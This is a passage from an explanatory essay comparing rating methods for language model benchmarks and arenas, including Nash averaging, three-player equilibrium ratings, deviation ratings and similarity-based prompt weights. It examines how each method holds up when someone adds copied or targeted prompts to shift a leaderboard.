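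Two prompts are clones if every model gets the same result on both, even if the questions are unrelated, so rewording a question doesn't get around the rule. But the rule also ignores how many prompts produce the same results. Suppose answers are marked right or wrong, and the target model passes 400 prompts that its only rival fails, while the rival passes one that the target fails. A clone-invariant rule must rate the models as if there were one prompt of each kind, so they tie. When answers are graded on a scale, results rarely match exactly, so fewer prompts count as clones and the guarantee covers fewer added prompts.

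### Nash averaging

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) treated the table of results as a game. One player picks a model to get a high score, and the other picks a task to make that score low. Both may choose at random, with any probabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities. A model's rating is its average score, with each task weighted by its equilibrium probability. If there are several equilibria, the rule uses the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the probabilities most evenly.

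Copies of a task have no effect because they give the task player no new options. A second copy only lets that player split the same probability between two identical choices.

In the earlier example with three models, the target model fails only prompt 4, X passes prompts 1 and 4, and Y passes only prompt 4.

| Prompts | Measure | Target model | Rival X | Rival Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 25% |
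| Original four | Nash average | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Three extra copies of prompt 4 | Accuracy | 43% | 71% | 57% |
| Three extra copies of prompt 4 | Nash average | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Original four and a new prompt that only Y passes | Accuracy | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Original four and a new prompt that only Y passes | Nash average | 50% | 42% | 50% |

The copies that put the target last on accuracy don't change its Nash average. But Nash averaging removes the target's lead even before the copies are added. At equilibrium, half the weight goes to prompt 4 and half to prompts 2 and 3, which only the target passes. Prompt 1 gets no weight, so X ties with Y even though X passes prompt 1 as well as every prompt Y passes.

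In the last two rows, adding a single prompt of a new kind, which only Y passes, moves X from joint first to last.

The target is safe in this example because it alone passes prompts 2 and 3. The player who picks models must therefore sometimes pick the target, and every model that this player uses at equilibrium ties for first. By the same argument, any weak model that is the only one to pass some prompt also ties for first. A prompt that every model fails would be worse, since the task player would always choose it and all models would tie at zero. The maintainer would have to remove such prompts first.

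Balduzzi and colleagues applied the rule to 20 players, most of them game-playing programs, on 54 Atari games. A human player tied for first, and the researchers concluded that the set contained too many games that suited the programs. They also caution that the rule takes control of the weights away from the user and that small changes in the data can make the equilibrium jump. In one example, three models tie until a parameter in the data reaches 0.5. Just past that point, one drops to a rating equivalent to an 18% chance of beating the leader.

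*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) adds that Nash averaging needs scores comparable across tasks, may judge models on only a few tasks, and can be very sensitive to which models are included.

### A prompt player, a king and a rebel

Liu and colleagues changed what the prompt player wants. Their game has three players:

| Player | Picks | Payoff |
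|---|---|---|
| King | A model | From −1 to +1, depending on how strongly the judge prefers its answer to the rebel's |
| Rebel | A model | The king's payoff with the sign reversed, or −1 if it picks the same model as the king |
| Prompt player | A prompt | The size of the king's payoff, ignoring the sign |

The prompt player therefore looks for prompts that separate models. A prompt on which the judge finds every answer equally bad gives the prompt player no payoff, so it can't dominate the ratings as it could under Nash averaging. The penalty for picking the same model prevents both model players from settling on one strong model. If they did, the prompt player would be indifferent between prompts.

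The rating of each choice is its regret, which is what a player would gain by switching to it while the others carry on as before:

$$\text{regret}_i(a)=u_i(a,x_{-i})-u_i(x).$$

Here $x$ is the equilibrium, $x_{-i}$ is the other players' part of it, and $u_i$ is player $i$'s average payoff. No player can gain by switching at an equilibrium, so the highest possible rating is zero. The published model ratings are the king player's ratings.

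A game like this can have many equilibria. Liu and colleagues found 80 in which no player randomises and computed another 128 in which players do. Each of the 128 implies different model ratings. To choose one, they start with every player choosing each option with equal probability, then track the equilibrium as they gradually make the players respond more sharply to payoffs.

Ordinary entropy is the wrong measure of evenness for this starting point. With prompt A and nine copies of prompt B, entropy is highest when each of the ten has a probability of 10%, so the copies of B start with a combined 90%. The procedure may then end at a different equilibrium from the one it would have reached if B had appeared only once.

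The game of Chicken shows how copied options can distort the choice of an equilibrium by its entropy. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In Liu and colleagues' version, each driver swerves 11 times out of 12 in the highest-entropy equilibrium. Adding a second, identical "straight" option makes this the lowest-entropy equilibrium.

Their replacement, affinity entropy, takes similarity into account:

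$$H(x)=\frac1p\Big[1-\sum_i (Ux)_i^{\,p+1}\Big].$$

The matrix $U$ records how similar each pair of choices is, scaled so that a choice with many copies doesn't count for more. In their experiments $p=1$. For A and the nine copies of B, the formula then reduces to

$$H=1-x_A^2-x_B^2,$$

where $x_B$ is the total probability of all nine copies. This is highest when $x_A$ and $x_B$ are both 50%, and it doesn't matter how the copies of B divide their half.

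With this correction, Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed first even after Liu and colleagues had added 500 copies of prompts chosen against it, although its Elo rank had already fallen sharply by the time they had added 250. When they used ordinary entropy instead, the equilibrium ratings were no longer invariant. Before they added any prompts, the equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models one or two places higher or lower.

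This guarantee does not cover near copies. The equilibrium rankings changed only gradually with the 1,000 noisy copies described earlier. But under the formula in the paper's main text, noise of this size gives a copy a similarity to its original of less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rankings may therefore have been stable mostly because of how the equilibrium works, and only slightly because of affinity entropy.

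### Ratings that depend on a few prompts

Copying a prompt doesn't change equilibrium ratings, partly because they give most prompts little or no weight. Liu and colleagues note that the ratings depend heavily on a small subset of prompts, the ones that separate the strongest models.

The 80 equilibria in which no player randomises are an extreme case. They involve only five of the 500 prompts, and each uses one, so a single request for a small Python function could decide the ratings of all 17 models. Such an equilibrium arises when one model beats every other outright on some prompt. The king and the prompt player then get their highest possible payoff, and the rebel loses whichever model it picks, so no player has a reason to switch.

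Adding a new prompt on which a rival beats every other model outright therefore creates a new equilibrium in which only that prompt counts. The selection procedure may not choose this equilibrium. On the original data, it chose a randomised equilibrium, which was the least risky of the 128 if the players failed to coordinate. But Liu and colleagues added only copies and near copies, so we can't tell from their results how far a few genuinely new prompts would move the ratings.

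### Deviation ratings

Marris and colleagues avoid having to choose an equilibrium. They use a looser concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a referee draws every player's choice from a joint distribution. No player would gain by ignoring the referee and committing in advance to one choice. The deviation rating of a choice is the gain from committing to it, averaged over the referee's draws:

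$$r_p(a')=\sum_a \sigma(a)\,\big[G_p(a',a_{-p})-G_p(a)\big].$$

Here $\sigma(a)$ is the probability of a combination of choices $a$, $a_{-p}$ denotes the other players' choices in $a$, and $G_p$ is player $p$'s payoff. The method looks for a distribution that minimizes the largest of these gains. It fixes the ratings of the choices that reach this maximum, then repeats the search for the rest. Several distributions may give the same answer, but the ratings are unique.

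Adding a copy of a prompt leaves the ratings unchanged. The copy repeats an existing constraint and lets the referee split the original prompt's probability between the two, but neither affects which gains are possible. Marris and colleagues also prove that the old ratings stay the same when the payoffs of an added choice are a weighted average of existing choices' payoffs.

Marris and colleagues tested the method on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, using results from August 2024. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first because each was especially good at a particular task, such as generating code for Claude and summarising for Gemini. Marris and colleagues consider the tie correct, since nobody can rank models with different strengths without assuming which strengths matter more. That is reasonable, but the tie may not help a buyer who has to choose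 one of the four.

The method rewards models for being unusual. In an Atari comparison with 20 players, a human rose from 18th under a plain average to 7th, because people do fairly well at games where the programs do poorly. On LiveBench, adding a nineteenth task at which a fifth model alone does well could probably bring that model close to the leaders, and a target that leads alone could probably lose its sole lead in the same way. The claim by Marris and colleagues that artificially skewed evaluation distributions won't change the ratings holds when someone repeats existing prompts, but new prompts change the game from which the ratings are computed.

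Both three-player methods need every model's result on every prompt. In Chatbot Arena only two models answer each prompt, so the test used LiveBench instead. An arena's operators could average votes by topic first, but they would then have to choose the topics.

Deviation ratings are practical to calculate for small benchmarks. The calculation requires solving a series of linear programs, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, with at most one program for each choice available to any player. Liu and colleagues say their own method can handle tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models on ordinary hardware, but that larger numbers would be difficult. Collecting the data can take more work than calculating the ratings. For 300 models and 5 million prompts, judging every pair of models once on every prompt would take about 220 billion comparisons.

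### Weighting prompts by similarity

A maintainer can also still average the scores but give similar prompts less weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) assumes that the benchmark designer has placed every task on a map where similar tasks are close together. The method draws a ball of radius $r$ around each task. Each point inside the balls counts as one vote, divided equally among the tasks whose balls contain it. A task's weight is its share of all the votes.

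They designed the method for near copies as well as exact ones, and call earlier guarantees for exact clones very brittle because the guarantees fail with a little noise. The method gives every task some weight, whereas the equilibrium rules can give a task none. A small shift in a task's position changes the weights only slightly, and adding a close copy barely changes the weights of tasks more than $2r$ away.

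Suppose that prompt A is far from nine versions of prompt B on a one-dimensional map with a radius of 1. The table gives the combined weight of the nine versions.

| Distance between neighbouring versions of B | Combined weight |
|---|---|
| 0 (exact copies) | 50% |
| 0.1 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 2 or more | 90% |

Someone who varies the prompts enough gets back the full 90% that equal weights would give. On a map with many dimensions, this takes little variation. In 100 dimensions, two balls whose centres are half a radius apart share only about 1% of their volume, so the method treats the prompts as almost unrelated. Embedding models commonly use hundreds of dimensions. To prevent this, a maintainer would need to simplify the map or choose a much larger radius, which would also merge more unrelated prompts.

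A similarity measure that compares wording can also be exploited. Someone can test the same weakness with questions on many different subjects, which the measure is unlikely to group together. They can also reduce the weight of prompts that the target passes. Suppose the target passes prompt A, which is alone in a group with 50% of the weight, and someone adds nine close variants of A that the target fails. The group still has 50% of the weight, but A now has only about 5%. A measure based on the models' results would prevent this, because the variants have different results from A, but it requires testing the models first.

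Computing exact weights is impractical for large benchmarks, since 500 balls can overlap in an enormous number of ways. Berriaud and Wattenhofer estimate the weights by random sampling. By their formula, about 42 million samples per task are enough to estimate every weight in an 18-task benchmark to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence, though far fewer would usually be enough.

### Equal weights for groups of prompts

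Fleisig and colleagues suggest a simpler version, in which the maintainer sorts prompts into groups, such as languages or clusters of similar questions, and gives each group the same total weight. With 40 languages, each gets 2.5% of the weight, and adding even a million Hungarian prompts can't raise Hungarian's share.

But equal weights make small groups much easier to influence. On a leaderboard with 100,000 votes, each vote normally has 0.001% of the weight. In a language with 20 votes, each would have 0.125%, or 125 times as much. Someone who adds 180 prompts in that language controls 90% of its votes and therefore 2.25% of the leaderboard's total weight. Without the groups, getting the same share would take about 2,300 prompts.

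The problem is worse when many groups are small. If 30 of the 40 languages had 20 votes each, adding 180 prompts to each of them would take 5,400 prompts, which would account for more than two thirds of the total weight. If all votes counted equally, they would account for about 5%. A maintainer can reduce this risk by requiring a minimum number of votes from many different people before a group gets its full weight.

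Grouping prompts by one feature also leaves the rating sensitive to additions that differ in another. Giving each language equal weight does not correct for an excess of English creative writing prompts, and within any group, someone can still add questions that the target model fails. Clustering prompts avoids defining groups by hand, but a new kind of prompt may form a new cluster with full weight. A slight change in wording can also move a prompt from a crowded cluster to a sparse one and greatly increase its weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer developed smooth weights partly to avoid such jumps.

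### Changing the Bradley-Terry formula

Fleisig and colleagues also propose a Bradley-Terry rule that uses similarity directly, though they haven't tested it. In the ordinary rule, a model with rating $\theta$ has a strength of $e^\theta$. The new rule gives each prompt and answer together, $x$, a score that adds up the strengths of the models behind similar items:

$$\tilde s(x)=\sum_z e^{\theta_{m(z)}}K(x,z).$$

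Here $z$ runs over every prompt and answer in the data, $m(z)$ is the model that wrote the answer, and $K$ measures similarity. The predicted chance that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ is then

$$\frac{\tilde s(a)}{\tilde s(a)+\tilde s(b)}.$$

The rule is meant to make each further battle matter less, because many similar battles raise the scores of both sides. Whether this works depends heavily on $K$. If $K$ compares only prompts, the two answers in a battle always get the same score, and the predicted chance is 50% whatever the ratings. If $K$ compares answers too, repeated battles can still keep their full influence. Suppose the same battle appears $n$ times and resembles nothing else in the data. Both scores contain a factor of $n$, which cancels out, but the battle still counts as $n$ votes in the fit. Any reduction in influence would have to come from overlap with other battles, so the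 rule needs testing before anyone relies on it.

Their other proposal, harmonic weighting, is meant for added models rather than added prompts. It gives more weight to wins by models that do well overall. At the best setting they tried, it cut the largest gain from adding copies of another model from 15 places to 8, although the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The weights depend on which model won, not on the prompt, so if the rival that benefits from targeted prompts is near the top, harmonic weighting could make its wins on those prompts count for more.

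### Do repeated prompts show what users want?

Lanctot and colleagues object that clone-invariant rules leave no way to give an important task more weight. If nine in ten users ask for B, giving B 90% of the weight reflects their experience better than giving it 50%. They prefer voting methods that treat each task as a voter and let the evaluator set the weights. Some of these methods are insensitive to copies of models, but copies of tasks still count as extra votes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of voting theory, but argue that an open arena needs protection from copies of both models and tasks.

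Marris and colleagues reply that the people who submit prompts to an arena may not represent language model users in general, and their prompts may not represent the tasks those users have. The number of prompts on a topic also depends on how much effort someone has put into submitting them. A reader can't tell from a table of results whether a thousand people need help with the same problem or one person has submitted it a thousand times.

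This reply shows that prompt counts are a poor measure of demand, but it doesn't show that every distinct prompt should get equal weight, or that equilibrium weights are the right ones. A maintainer who wants the ranking to reflect demand could measure it separately, for example with a survey of users, and fix the weight of each category in advance. If coding gets 30% of the weight, adding more coding prompts doesn't change its share. Someone could still add coding questions chosen because the target fails them, and whoever runs the survey would have some influence over the ranking.

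If nine people submit B and the site runs the models afresh each time, the maintainer can average the nine results and still count B once. That average measures performance on B more precisely than a single result would. Precision doesn't improve if the site copies an old result instead of rerunning the models.

Maintainers could also publish a clone-invariant ranking beside the usual one. If a model ranked first in one and tenth in the other, readers would know that its place depends heavily on how often certain prompts appear, and they could check whether they care about those prompts.
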